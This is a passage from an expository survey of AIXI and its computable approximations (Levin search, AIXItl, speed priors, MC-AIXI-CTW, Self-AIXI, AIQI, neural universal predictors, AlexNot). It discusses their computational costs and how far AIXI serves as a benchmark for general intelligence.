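The factor 2^l is the same for a ten-digit number as for a thousand-digit one, so Levin search stays within a constant factor of the best program as problems grow, even if nobody knows which program that is. But the constant can be very large. Suppose the best program needs 1,000 steps, on a computer that takes a billion steps per second. Levin search could take about a second if that program is 20 bits long, about 36 years if it is 50 bits long, and about 4 × 10^16 years if it is 100 bits long.

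Hutter points out that reinforcement learning can't be put into the form Levin search needs. An agent can check a proposed factorization by multiplying the factors, but it has no quick way to check that an action was the best one available.

In the same paper Hutter gets rid of the large multiplying factor. His algorithm takes any well-defined problem and solves it in a time of at most

5 × t_p(x) + d_p × (time to calculate t_p(x)) + c_p

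Here x is the case to solve, p is any program that provably solves the problem, and t_p(x) is a provable limit on how long p takes. The constants d_p and c_p depend on p but not on x.

Hutter's algorithm divides the computer's time among three processes. The first takes 10% of the time and searches all possible proofs in order for any showing that some program solves the problem within some time limit. The second takes another 10% and calculates those limits for the case at hand. The third uses the remaining 80% to run whichever program has the lowest limit so far, first for one step, then for two, then four, and so on until a run produces the answer. Hutter's example is multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers, which takes about 2n³ steps by the schoolbook method. If a provably correct method exists that takes only n² log n steps, his algorithm would come within a factor of five of it on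 large enough tables, even if no one had discovered that method.

The constant c_p includes the time taken by the proof search, and is roughly 40 × 2^(L+1) × L² steps for a proof L bits long. For a proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, c_p is more than 10^302 steps. Hutter calls his bounds "tremendous" and offers the result partly as a warning about the usual way of comparing algorithms, which ignores constants and so treats a factor of 10^42 the same as a factor of 1.

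### AIXItl

AIXItl, Hutter's computable variant, also relies on a search through proofs. The t in its name is the number of steps a program may take in each cycle, and the l is the greatest length it may have. The difficulty is how to choose between programs. The right measure would be the reward each program can expect under AIXI's universal mixture, but that quantity is incomputable. So every candidate program has to output two things in each cycle, an action and an estimate of the total reward it will go on to collect. AIXItl then works as follows:

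1. Before the first cycle, go through every string up to a chosen length and keep those that are valid proofs that some program never overestimates its own expected reward.
2. Discard any of these programs that are longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining program on the history so far for up to t steps. If a program hasn't answered by then, treat its estimate as zero.
4. Take the action that comes with the highest estimate.

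The proofs in the first step are essential because they guarantee that a program's expected performance is at least as good as its estimate, which makes a high estimate a good reason to follow the program. Without the proofs, a program that always output the highest possible estimate would control the agent in every cycle.

There are about 2^l programs and each gets t steps, so AIXItl needs on the order of t·2^l time per cycle, on top of the initial proof search. Hutter describes it as superior to any other agent with the same limits, but this is true only when programs are compared by their justified estimates. However well a program would act, AIXItl ignores it if no short proof shows that its estimates are safe.

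AIXItl leaves planning to the candidate programs. A more literal calculation of AIXI's formula would also have to consider every possible course of events up to the horizon. With two actions and four possible percepts (combinations of observation and reward), each step multiplies the number of courses by eight, so twenty steps give 8^20, or about 10^18. Four percepts is also a very small number. A black-and-white camera image of 10 by 10 pixels can take 2^100 forms, about 10^30, so even a single step would have too many possibilities to consider.

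### What the largest budget would buy

As of September 2025, the largest published estimate of the computation used to train an AI model was 5 × 10^26 operations. There are about 1.2 × 10^24 strings of 80 bits. If each operation runs one step of a program, that much computation could run every 80-bit string for about 400 steps, which would be a single cycle of AIXItl with l set to 80 and t set to 400.

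Eighty bits is ten characters of ordinary text. A thousand times more computing power would add about ten bits, or a little more than one character. If the agent also had to run the programs on each of the 10^18 courses of events from the planning example, the original amount of computing power would be enough to run 28-bit programs for one step each. Nobody knows the length of the shortest program that predicts everyday surroundings well, but it is hard to believe that it fits in ten characters and runs in 400 steps.

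AIXI is brute force in the sense that its formula sums over every program that fits the history and every possible future, and nothing learned from one program helps to find or exclude another. The universal prior gives shorter programs more weight, but every program still has to run. By contrast, a person shown the numbers 3, 7, 11, 15 notices that the gaps are equal and writes down 19, without considering the formulas that this observation makes irrelevant.

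The formula, though, defines a result without dictating how to compute it. Adding the numbers from 1 to a million in order takes 999,999 additions, but n(n + 1)/2 gives the same total in three operations. Levin search and AIXItl are brute-force methods, so the amount of computation they need doesn't prove that every general method needs as much.

### Does a universal predictor have to be complicated?

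Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that there is a limit to how close a short, elegant program can come to Solomonoff induction, even with unlimited computing time and data. His standard for success is lenient, since a predictor counts as learning a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however late.

The proof starts by constructing, for any computable predictor, a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong. A program generates this sequence by running the predictor and printing the opposite of each prediction. The program consists of the predictor and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. Every simple predictor therefore mispredicts every symbol of at least one simple sequence. So a predictor that learns all sequences with a Kolmogorov complexity of up to n bits must itself have a complexity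 of at least about n bits.

The limit is nearly exact, because Legg also constructs a predictor of about n + 2 log₂ n bits that can learn to predict any sequence generated by a program of up to n bits. Most of its length is one stored number, the count of programs up to n bits long that print forever. With this number, the predictor can run all the short programs until that many have produced enough output, without waiting for the rest. For n = 1,000 it needs about 1,021 bits plus a constant. No general procedure could calculate the stored number, so someone would have to supply it.

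Legg adds that mathematicians could not find the most powerful predictors by proof. For any consistent formal system of the relevant kind, there is a limit on n above which the system cannot prove that any particular program learns all sequences of complexity up to n. He estimates that this limit is on the order of 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of system and machine. He concludes that, beyond some point, very general predictors have to be developed mainly by experiment.

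Legg's theorem is less of an obstacle to practical prediction than it sounds, because it is a worst-case result. A predictor fails his test if it misses even one sequence in the class. He also shows that the sequences that cause these failures are extremely slow to compute. A single short predictor learns every sequence for which some program reaches the nth symbol in fewer than 2^n steps for all large enough n. After seeing n symbols, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts the next symbol using the first one whose output matches. A source that takes longer than 2^n steps would need more than 10^30 steps to reach its hundredth symbol, so nobody will ever observe much of such a sequence.

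The short predictor still takes too long to run to be useful in practice. After n symbols, it needs about 4^(n+1) steps to predict the next one, so the budget of 5 × 10^26 operations is enough for one prediction after 43 symbols but not for one after 44. Legg's theorem concerns the length of a predictor rather than its running time.

### Speed priors

Since slow programs cause much of the trouble, a natural remedy is to give them less weight. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a prior of this kind in 2002 and called it the speed prior. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, studied it alongside a variant of their own:

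Schmidhuber's prior: S_Fast(x) ≈ the sum of 2^(−2 × length(p)) / time(p, x)

Their variant: S_Kt(x) = the sum of 2^(−length(p)) / time(p, x)

Both sums run over the programs p that print x, and time(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to do it. (Schmidhuber's definition has a different form but agrees with the first line up to a constant factor.) In the variant, doubling the running time lowers a program's weight as much as adding one bit of length. A 10-bit program that takes 1,024 steps has the same weight as a 15-bit program that takes 32. The strings that no program can print within a million steps together have at most a millionth of the total probability.

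Using a speed prior thus means assuming that things which take a long time to compute are unlikely to occur. If that assumption holds, prediction suffers very little. Filan and colleagues consider sequences that a program can generate in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length. If such a sequence has no randomness, a predictor using either Schmidhuber's prior or the variant makes a number of errors that grows only with the logarithm of the length. For random sources whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, the variant's expected loss over n symbols exceeds that of a predictor that knows the source by at most the order of √(n log n). Whether Schmidhuber's prior does as well on random sources is an open question.

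Unlike Solomonoff's prior, both of these priors have the advantage of being computable. The methods that Filan and colleagues give take exponential time for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential time for the variant, where the exponent itself grows exponentially. They use another adversarial sequence to prove that no method can approximate either prior in polynomial time for all strings. If such a method existed, a program could use it to print the less likely symbol each time. The predictor should make few errors on that sequence, because generating it would take only polynomial time, but it would make an error at every symbol, which is a contradiction.

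This too is a worst-case result, and Filan and colleagues found a large exception to it. When the data comes from a polynomial-time program with no randomness, Schmidhuber's prior takes only polynomial time to approximate. The method tries programs in phases, doubling the steps each program gets in each new phase, and can stop once the programs it has found account for nearly all the probability. This happens early if a short, fast program explains the data. The variant still takes exponential time on the same sequences.

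"Polynomial" here means polynomial in the length of the data. The limit that Filan and colleagues derive also contains a factor of 2^(2 × length), where the length is that of the program that generates the data. If that program is 40 bits long, the factor is 2^80, the number of 80-bit strings. An agent with a speed prior can avoid spending time on slow explanations, but it still has to search for the fast ones.

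A designer can reduce the computation by giving up some generality. Filan and colleagues contrast speed priors with a method that Vladimir Vovk published in 1989. The user first limits the program length and running time a source may use, and the method then predicts all sources within those limits in polynomial time. It can fail on a source whose running time grows as a slightly higher power of the sequence length than the user allowed. Adversarial sequences don't break its guarantee, because a source must exceed the limits to print the opposite of the method's predictions.

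### One-way functions and typical data

Each adversarial sequence discussed so far comes from a source built to defeat one particular predictor. Prediction might still be easy on typical data, but whether it is depends on a question from cryptography.

A one-way function is easy to calculate but hard to reverse, even for typical inputs. Multiplying two large primes is the standard candidate, since nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product. Cryptographers can use any one-way function to build a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random key into a long sequence that no efficient procedure can tell apart from coin flips.

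Suppose a pseudorandom generator is a 2,000-bit program, its key has 256 bits, and its output is a million bits long. A program of about 2,256 bits can then print the whole sequence, so the sequence is simple by AIXI's standards, and Solomonoff induction would make at most about 2,256 errors. An efficient predictor without the key would get about half of the million bits wrong. This is an average-case result, because it holds for almost every key and for every efficient predictor at once. If one-way functions exist, no efficient method can match Solomonoff induction, even on typical data from a source that runs quickly.

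Russell Impagliazzo and Levin proved in 1990 that, conversely, if one-way functions do not exist, an efficient algorithm can do a version of universal prediction. Given data from any efficient random process, it can estimate what comes next nearly as well as possible in typical cases, without being told what the process is. So either secure cryptography or efficient universal prediction of this kind is possible, but not both. Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima built on this work in 2023 to construct general learning algorithms that would work if one-way functions did not exist.

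Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, which is itself an open conjecture. Most cryptographers assume that they exist, and the security of online banking depends on it. If they do exist, no efficient general method can predict everything that Solomonoff induction could predict from quickly produced data, so searching for one is a mistake.

An agent doesn't need to predict everything. To produce an adversarial sequence, a source needs access to the predictor's program and enough computing power to run it. The weather has neither, and few things in nature have both, though a skilled poker player or a rival trader may come close. Pseudorandom sequences are common on the internet, but a robot can cross a room or a program can translate a letter without decrypting anyone's messages. The theorems leave open whether accurate inference on speech,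 images or the motion of objects is possible with little computation. That depends on how much structure such data has and whether a method that looks for only some kinds of structure can find it.

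## How do working approximations avoid searching every program?

Every working approximation to AIXI gives up the full search over programs. One considers only a family of hypotheses for which Bayes' rule can be computed efficiently. Others do the heavy computation once, by training a neural network, or search only programs built from concepts that a designer has chosen. Self-AIXI and AIQI replace AIXI's planning but keep inference over a universal class of hypotheses, so they are mainly of theoretical interest.

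### An exact average over a small family

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) presented what they call the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces the set of all programs with prediction suffix trees. A suffix tree branches on the most recent bit of the history, then on the bit before it, and so on until it reaches a leaf. The leaf holds the probability that the next bit is 1, estimated from what followed the same recent bits earlier in the history. If a zeros and b ones followed those bits, the estimate is (b + ½)/(a + b + 1).

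Even this family is huge. If trees may look back at most one bit, there are two of them. With a limit of five bits there are 458,330, and with a limit of ten there are more than 10^181. Context-tree weighting (CTW), a method from the 1990s, averages over all of them without visiting them one by one. It stores a single large tree and calculates a weighted probability of the data for each node, starting from the bottom:

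P(node) = ½ × (probability if the tree stops here) + ½ × P(branch for 0) × P(branch for 1)

At the bottom level, P(node) is the leaf's own probability for its data. At the top node, it is the sum of every suffix tree's probability for the data, each multiplied by that tree's prior weight. The prior halves a tree's weight for every bit needed to describe its shape, much as the universal prior does for programs.

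A limit of one bit is small enough to check by hand. Suppose the history starts with a 0 and continues 1010:

| Tree | Prior | Probability of 1010 | Posterior | Chance that the next bit is 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores the past | 1/2 | 3/128 | 1/7 | 1/2 |
| Looks at the last bit | 1/2 | 18/128 | 6/7 | 5/6 |

The average prediction is 11/14, or about 0.79. With a limit of D bits, each new bit of data changes only the D + 1 nodes on one path through the stored tree. For a limit of ten, that means 11 small updates instead of 10^181 separate calculations. This is possible because the trees, unlike arbitrary programs, share parts, so the counts at one node serve every tree that includes it.

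The agent writes its actions, observations and rewards as one string of bits, and the trees predict only the bits that come from the environment. Veness and colleagues prove that the predictions converge if the next observation and reward depend only on a limited stretch of recent history, the rules governing them stay the same, and the trees look back far enough. The total squared error then grows only with the logarithm of the number of cycles, so the average error per cycle shrinks towards zero.

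Outside that class the guarantee fails, even for very simple sequences. In 101001000100001..., each run of zeros is one longer than the last. A short program can print this, and Solomonoff induction would make a limited number of errors on it. But once the runs are longer than the context the trees use, that context contains only zeros before each 1, so it doesn't indicate when the 1 is due. The trees miss every 1 from then on.

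### Sampling the future

The other half of AIXI's cost is planning, which has to consider every possible course of events up to the horizon. MC-AIXI-CTW samples some of them with a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a method that had worked well in computer Go. One simulation goes as follows:

1. Starting from the present, choose an action, favouring actions with a high average reward in earlier simulations and actions that few simulations have tried.
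2. Draw an observation and a reward at random from the CTW predictions.
3. Repeat until the simulation reaches a situation that is not yet in the search tree. Add it, then take random actions up to the horizon.
4. Use the total reward to update the average for every situation along the way.

The bonus for rarely tried actions in the first step is C × √(ln T / T_a), where T is the number of visits to the situation, T_a is the number of times the action was tried there, and C is a constant that the designer sets. After 100 visits, the bonus is about 1.07C for an action tried 4 times and 0.23C for one tried 90 times. The search therefore spends most of its time on promising actions without abandoning the others.

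As the number of simulations grows, the averages converge to the values that the full planning calculation would give for the same predictions. The agent can stop at any time and take the action with the best average so far. It doesn't have to list every possible observation, because only the ones it samples enter the search tree.

MC-AIXI-CTW loses AIXI's way of exploring. AIXI tries an uncertain action when what it learns could bring more reward later in its life. In the experiments, MC-AIXI-CTW looked only 2 to 12 steps ahead, so it couldn't take most of those later rewards into account. Veness and colleagues made it take random actions instead, often at first and then less and less.

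### From a four-cell maze to Pac-Man

They tested the agent on nine small tasks. It first learned while exploring, and they then measured its average reward over 5,000 cycles without exploration. On eight of the tasks it came close to the best possible performance. These are the resources it needed for four of them, on an ordinary workstation of the time:

| Task | Cycles of experience | Simulations per decision | Time per decision |
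| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four-cell maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 s |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 s |

In the tiger task, one of two doors hides a tiger and the other hides gold. The agent gets a reward of 10 for opening the door with the gold and a penalty of 100 for opening the door with the tiger. It can also listen for the tiger, which carries a penalty of 1 and gives the right answer 85% of the time. In tic-tac-toe, the agent played an opponent that moved at random. Kuhn poker uses a deck of three cards, and the agent needed five million cycles to learn to play it well. The agent was not told the rules of any of these games, so it even had to learn which moves were legal in tic-tac-toe.

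MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat two earlier general-purpose learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ. Veness and colleagues also compared its tree search with a simpler planner that averages random continuations of each first action, and the two did about equally well on most tasks. The exception was a version of the tiger task in which the agent has to listen while sitting down and then stand up before opening a door. There the tree search averaged a reward of 3.97 per cycle, and the simpler planner averaged −0.97.

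The ninth task was a version of Pac-Man with about 10^60 possible states. The agent could not see the whole maze. It received 16 bits per cycle about nearby walls, ghosts in its line of sight, and food it could see or smell. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. Its play improved with more experience and more simulations, though nobody knows the best possible score. Each cycle took up 26 bits and the trees used only the previous 96 bits, so the agent was predicting from fewer than four cycles of history.

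*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), a shorter paper on the same approach, claims that AIXI's generality "can be largely preserved". The results support the narrower claim that one program can learn several unrelated small games without being redesigned for each. Veness and colleagues wrote that it would be unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real images or sound.

### Self-AIXI predicts its own actions

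AIXI works out its future actions by finding the best one in every situation it might reach. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent, Self-AIXI, that predicts its future actions instead. Self-AIXI has the same mixture of environments as AIXI, plus a mixture of policies that it updates by Bayes' rule as it observes its own behaviour. For each available action, it estimates the reward from taking that action now and then behaving as it expects itself to behave, and it takes the action with the highest estimate.

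The agent estimates that this choice is at least as good as the behaviour it predicted for itself. The choice then becomes new evidence about how the agent behaves, so its later predictions include any improvement. AlphaZero and MuZero, two game-playing systems, similarly train a network to predict the moves that their search selects. The network stores the results of past planning, whereas a pure planner starts again at every step.

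The earlier example with two buttons shows what can go wrong. The left button always gives 0.2, and the right one has a 1/9 chance of giving 1 on every step. With three steps left, AIXI presses right, because it would keep pressing right if the first press gave 1. Suppose Self-AIXI predicts with certainty that it will press left on every later step, whatever happens. Pressing right is then worth only 1/9 × 1.4 + 8/9 × 0.4, or about 0.51, while pressing left is worth 0.6. So it presses left and gets no evidence about what it would do after the right button gives 1.

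Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's, but their proof assumes that cases like this don't occur. Their condition, "sensible off-policy", limits how much worse the agent's predicted behaviour may be after actions it would not normally take. They conjecture that Self-AIXI satisfies the condition except in exotic cases. They also assume that the mixtures include the true environment and the agent's own policy. Kim and Lee later proved a version of the result without the off-policy assumption, allowing a small margin of error.

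In Catt and colleagues' experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI that used context tree weighting (CTW) and tree search outperformed a similar approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two. They classify the ideal Self-AIXI agent as impractical. It does not search exhaustively through futures, but its universal version needs Bayesian inference over all computable policies as well as all computable environments.

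### AIQI predicts returns

Kim and Lee's AIQI predicts the return of each available action instead of modeling the environment. The return is the reward the agent will collect over the next H steps, with later rewards counting for less. AIQI takes the action with the highest expected return, except in a fixed fraction of cycles, when it acts at random. Most practical reinforcement learning is also "model-free" in this sense, but all earlier agents with comparable optimality proofs relied on a model of the environment.

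The agent has to wait for a return before it can learn from it. If H is 3, the return for cycle 10 includes the rewards from cycles 10, 11 and 12, so the agent can't use it until cycle 13. AIQI handles this delay by running several predictors in rotation. With three, the predictor for cycle 13 learns from the returns for cycles 10, 7, 4 and 1, which are all complete by then. The predictor for cycle 14 uses those for cycles 11, 8, 5 and 2.

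AIQI is guaranteed to eventually come within any chosen ε of the best possible if its hypotheses include the true distribution of returns under its own policy, a condition called a "grain of truth". This condition is circular because the policy depends on the predictions, which depend on the hypotheses. Kim and Lee satisfy it with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that can answer questions about machines that consult the same device.

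AIQI can lack a property called self-optimization, which AIXI has. Roughly, suppose some other policy learns to act optimally in every environment of a class. AIXI would also come to act optimally along the histories that policy produces, but AIQI might not, because it predicts the results of its own behaviour.

### Paying for inference in advance

Amortized inference means training a neural network once, on many sequences from many sources. This training can take a great deal of computation, but each later prediction takes only one pass through the network.

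Suppose half the coins in a collection are fair and half always land heads. Someone picks coins at random, flips each one three times and trains a network to predict the flips. Of the sequences that begin with two heads, 90% continue with a third. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, since after two heads there is a 4/5 chance that the coin always lands heads, and 4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × ½ = 0.9. The usual training objective, log loss, penalizes the network more the less probability it gave to the symbol that came next. The network therefore does best by outputting 0.9, though nobody has programmed in Bayes' rule or the fact that there are two kinds of coin.

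In *Learning Universal Predictors*, a Google DeepMind paper co-written by Hutter, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained networks on the output of random programs. This avoids the hard search for a program that explains given data, because generating data from a random program only requires running it. If the programs' bits come from coin flips, their outputs follow the universal prior, and a network that predicted them perfectly would be doing Solomonoff induction. In practice, programs have to stop at some point, so a real network could at best learn a version that limits program length, running time and output.

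Grau-Moya and colleagues wrote the programs in BrainPhoque, a language with seven instructions. Each program ran for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and printed up to 256 symbols. They trained five kinds of network in three sizes, including Transformers, the design behind most language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward. Each training run used 500,000 batches of 128 sequences. For comparison, they also trained networks on data from random suffix trees and on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing a string.

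The suffix-tree results are the clearest because CTW gives the exact Bayesian prediction to compare against. The largest Transformer matched it, and the largest LSTM came close. Nobody can calculate the ideal prediction for the output of random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues compared the networks with a bound based on the length of the program behind each sequence. All the networks beat this bound without seeing the programs, but the researchers call it "rather loose". Larger networks did better, and sequences from longer programs were harder to predict.

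Transformers trained only on random programs also became slightly more accurate on the algorithmic tasks, which suggests that some of what they had learned was general. But Transformers did badly on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as those in training, while LSTMs did better. A predictor that had identified the program behind a sequence could keep predicting it at any length, so the Transformers had probably learned something less general. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their networks have the universality of Solomonoff induction.

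Amortization also limits the computation behind each prediction. Unless a network learns a shortcut, it needs about as many layers as the program has steps. A model can do more sequential computation by writing out intermediate steps, as language models do in chain-of-thought reasoning, but each prediction then requires more compute.

### The cost of being slightly wrong

Training never reaches the exact optimum. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) calculate how much the Bayesian guarantee weakens when a predictor's expected log loss is within η bits of the best possible. The extra squared error, averaged over environments in proportion to their prior weights, is at most a constant times η.

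For a single environment, the extra error can be as large as a constant times η × 2^K, where K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose the opening of a sequence has a probability of 2^(−20) under the mixture. A predictor could treat the next 10,000 symbols as coin flips and still be within 0.01 bits of the optimum, because training data almost never contains this opening. If the opening had a probability of 2^(−30), the predictor could do the same for 10 million symbols. Exact Solomonoff induction avoids this problem because its error bound grows only in proportion to K.

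Li and Teng prove that a predictor can have a low average loss and still fail this badly, though they don't show that trained networks do. They also bound the total error when the environments in use differ from those in training. If no environment is more than C times as common in use as in training, the bound grows with log C + Cη. This gives a reason to add training data for tasks that are important but rare.

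### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

Language models are also trained on log loss, but on text written by people instead of the output of random programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that one could see these models' ability to learn new tasks from a few examples as a sign of "a rough approximation of Solomonoff induction". Li and Teng use their theory to explain why a model can have high average scores and still fail in rare situations. In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) start from the equivalence between ideal prediction and ideal compression, and describe their neural network as an attempt to approximate the best possible compressor.

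Under the theorem behind these comparisons, an optimally trained network predicts like a Bayesian mixture of the sources that produced its training data. For a language model, those sources are people and their documents, weighted by how often each kind of text appears. The theorem does not imply that these weights equal 2^(−length). The experiments with suffix trees show that networks can learn Bayesian prediction from simple sources, which makes it plausible that language models do something similar with text. But nobody can check a language model the same way, because the exact Bayesian answer for human text is unknown.

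*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that good compression is weak evidence that a language model approximates Solomonoff induction. Any decent predictor exploits regularities such as repeated phrases, and so does LZW, a simple compression method that builds a dictionary of strings it has already seen. LZW would shorten a long repetition of "29" but not the digits of π, although a short program can print either. A model can therefore have low loss without favoring short programs.

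This objection seems right about what the evidence shows, though it doesn't prove that language models have no bias towards short programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues cite research suggesting that neural networks are biased towards simple functions even before training. The earlier result on pseudorandom generators sets a firmer limit. If one-way functions exist, language models can't fully match Solomonoff induction, because they are efficient predictors. Calling what they do "approximate Solomonoff induction" is therefore an analogy, but the theory does support calling it approximate Bayesian prediction over human text.

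The narrower mixture is probably an advantage, because human text is about the things people want help with. Random programs so rarely print English that training on their output would teach a network almost nothing about the language.

### AlexNot and built-in assumptions

Searching for programs directly can also work if the designer chooses the language well. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) tests this with AlexNot, a system without a neural network. AlexNot attempts ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that each show a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden rule changes them. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and the benchmark's designers removed puzzles that brute-force search could solve.

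AlexNot looks for programs that compress the examples well, which favours short programs that make few mistakes. Its evolutionary search builds new candidates from good ones, and it keeps a range of possible answers with approximate probabilities. Case and Danger report that it solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle.

They compare this with the best entries in the 2025 contest. According to ARC Prize, which runs the contest, the top three scored 24.0%, 16.5% and 12.6%, at $0.20 per puzzle. AlexNot was more than 5,000 times cheaper. But the contest entries were scored on private puzzles, while AlexNot's score is self-reported and comes from public ones, so similar percentages don't show similar ability. The contest also restricted entrants to modest hardware, so its scores don't show what the largest trained models can do.

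Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest, and report that the combination scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. This suggests that AlexNot solves some puzzles that NVARC misses. The size of the gain is uncertain because NVARC's score of 24.0% may come from a different set of hidden puzzles.

In thirty seconds, at a billion steps per second, Levin search is sure to find a program that runs for 1,000 steps only if the program is no longer than about 25 bits. AlexNot gets further because its pattern-matchers steer it towards ideas such as movement, counting and sameness. Suppose the instruction "move every object down until it touches something" takes 60 bits in a general-purpose language and 20 bits in a language that already has words for objects and movement. A search that tries shorter programs first would then be about a trillion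 (2^40) times faster in the second language.

These assumptions suit ARC-AGI-2 particularly well, because the benchmark's designers limited its rules to such concepts. They would help little with a rule about prime numbers or English spelling. Case and Danger present a separate version, AlexNot-ODE, for finding the differential equations behind noisy measurements. As with the choice of universal machine for AIXI, much of the knowledge is built into the language before the search begins.

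The approximations compare as follows:

| System | Model class | Search method | Guarantee kept | Guarantee lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MC-AIXI-CTW | Suffix trees of limited depth | Exact average over trees, sampled futures | Predictions converge if a limited stretch of history is enough | Learning every computable environment |
| Self-AIXI | All computable environments and policies, in its universal version | Predicts its own later actions | Expected performance approaches AIXI's | Convergence without assumptions about its self-predictions |
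| AIQI | Return predictors that include the true one | Compares predicted returns | Eventually within ε of the best possible | Self-optimization |
| Network trained on random programs | Whatever the network can represent and learn | One long training run, then one pass per prediction | Small extra error on average, if the loss is near the optimum | A small error bound for every environment |
| Language model | The same, with human text as the data | The same | The same, for text like the training data | Weighting by program length |
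| AlexNot | Programs built from chosen concepts | Evolutionary search with pattern-matchers | None proved, but people can read and check each program | Finding the best program |

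## Is AIXI a useful guide to building general intelligence?

Researchers could use AIXI as a blueprint to approximate, a yardstick for real systems, or a simple model in which to look for safety problems. It is a poor blueprint because working approximations succeed mostly because of shortcuts that aren't in AIXI's definition. The other two uses are easier to defend, but each depends on assumptions that its supporters don't always state.

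### The top of a scale

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Hutter and Legg, still uses AIXI as an upper bound on intelligence. The paper places all machines on one scale. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the point where a machine roughly matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is much further up, where a machine outperforms large groups of experts in virtually every field. As a rough picture, an ASI would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated specialists who spend ten years on a single problem. AIXI is the top of the scale, which real machines can approach but never reach.

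The scale is based on the Legg–Hutter score, an agent's expected reward over all computable tasks, with more weight on tasks that have short programs. A toy version with three tasks shows how it behaves:

| Task | Weight on machine 1 | Weight on machine 2 | Agent X's reward | Agent Y's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

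On machine 1, both agents score 0.5, though they have no ability in common. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that agents with similar scores can have very different strengths. On machine 2, X scores 0.25 and Y scores 0.75, so the ranking depends on which universal machine sets the weights. Leike and Hutter proved an extreme case in which AIXI itself scores close to the minimum. AIXI is therefore an upper bound only once someone has fixed the machine. Genewein and colleagues accept that this choice may matter in practice and say they don't mean the score literally. They use it to explain why intelligence might be a continuum that extends far beyond people.

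A trained language model has already been trained on a large part of the internet, while AIXI starts with no data. A fair comparison would therefore be between AIXI and the network's design and training method, or between the trained model and AIXI after it has received the same training data. A specialized method may still beat AIXI on a narrow set of tests, but AIXI must eventually outperform it as the tests become more varied.

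### What can the bound tell an engineer?

Genewein and colleagues compare AIXI with thermodynamics, which also doesn't translate directly into a recipe for a modern engine. The comparison overstates AIXI's usefulness, because thermodynamics gives engineers a limit they can calculate. An engine that takes in heat at 600 kelvin and releases it at 300 kelvin can turn at most half of that heat into work, so the designers of an engine that manages 30% know how much they could still improve it. Nobody can calculate AIXI's score, or any real system's score, so AI developers can't measure how far their systems fall short of AIXI.

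Precisely stated theoretical limits often matter little in practice. Genewein and colleagues expect that even a superintelligence could not play provably perfect chess, because the tree of possible games is too large. But a program can play extremely well without searching the whole tree. Ruling out a practical ability requires showing that a task is hard to solve even approximately, and few such results exist. In general, the only way to learn how closely a solution can be approximated with a given amount of compute is to find approximations and run them. Genewein and colleagues therefore recommend starting forecasts with measured trends and using theory as a supplement.

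AIXI may be more useful as a guide to designing tests. AI systems are catching up with human experts on many benchmarks, and a test that compares machines with people can't rank machines that are all better than people. One alternative is to generate puzzles from programs of increasing length, as the recent benchmark SuperARC does. The supply of harder puzzles never runs out, and nobody has to solve them by hand, because the generating program determines the answer. But a high score on these puzzles may not predict performance in medicine or law.

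A more ambitious claim is that universal induction explains why learning works at all. If every possible sequence of symbols were equally likely, past symbols would not help predict later ones, and all predictors would do equally well on average. This is a version of the "no free lunch" problem. Real predictors do better, so they must favour some sequences over others, and the problem is to say which preference is justified. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that algorithmic information theory, the field built on Kolmogorov complexity, has the only known answer. It proves that if a version of Solomonoff induction with access to an oracle does worse than another predictor, the gap is at most the amount of information about the data built into that predictor.

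Suppose someone flips a coin 1,000 times and copies the results into a predictor's program. That predictor makes no errors on the sequence, while Solomonoff induction incurs about 1,000 bits more loss. The theorem allows this gap because the predictor's program contains 1,000 bits of the answer. Solomonoff induction is therefore a natural standard for a learner with no advance knowledge of the data. The paper describes the evidence that modern AI systems fit this ideal as preliminary. The theorem also doesn't show how to find a predictor that runs quickly.

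### How far does the chess comparison hold?

Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) compare AIXI to an ideal chess computer in *Exploratory Engineering in AI*. With enough computing power, a machine could play perfect chess by working through the consequences of every possible combination of moves. They write that AIXI similarly "brute-forces the problem of general intelligence" by considering every action in every possible universe.

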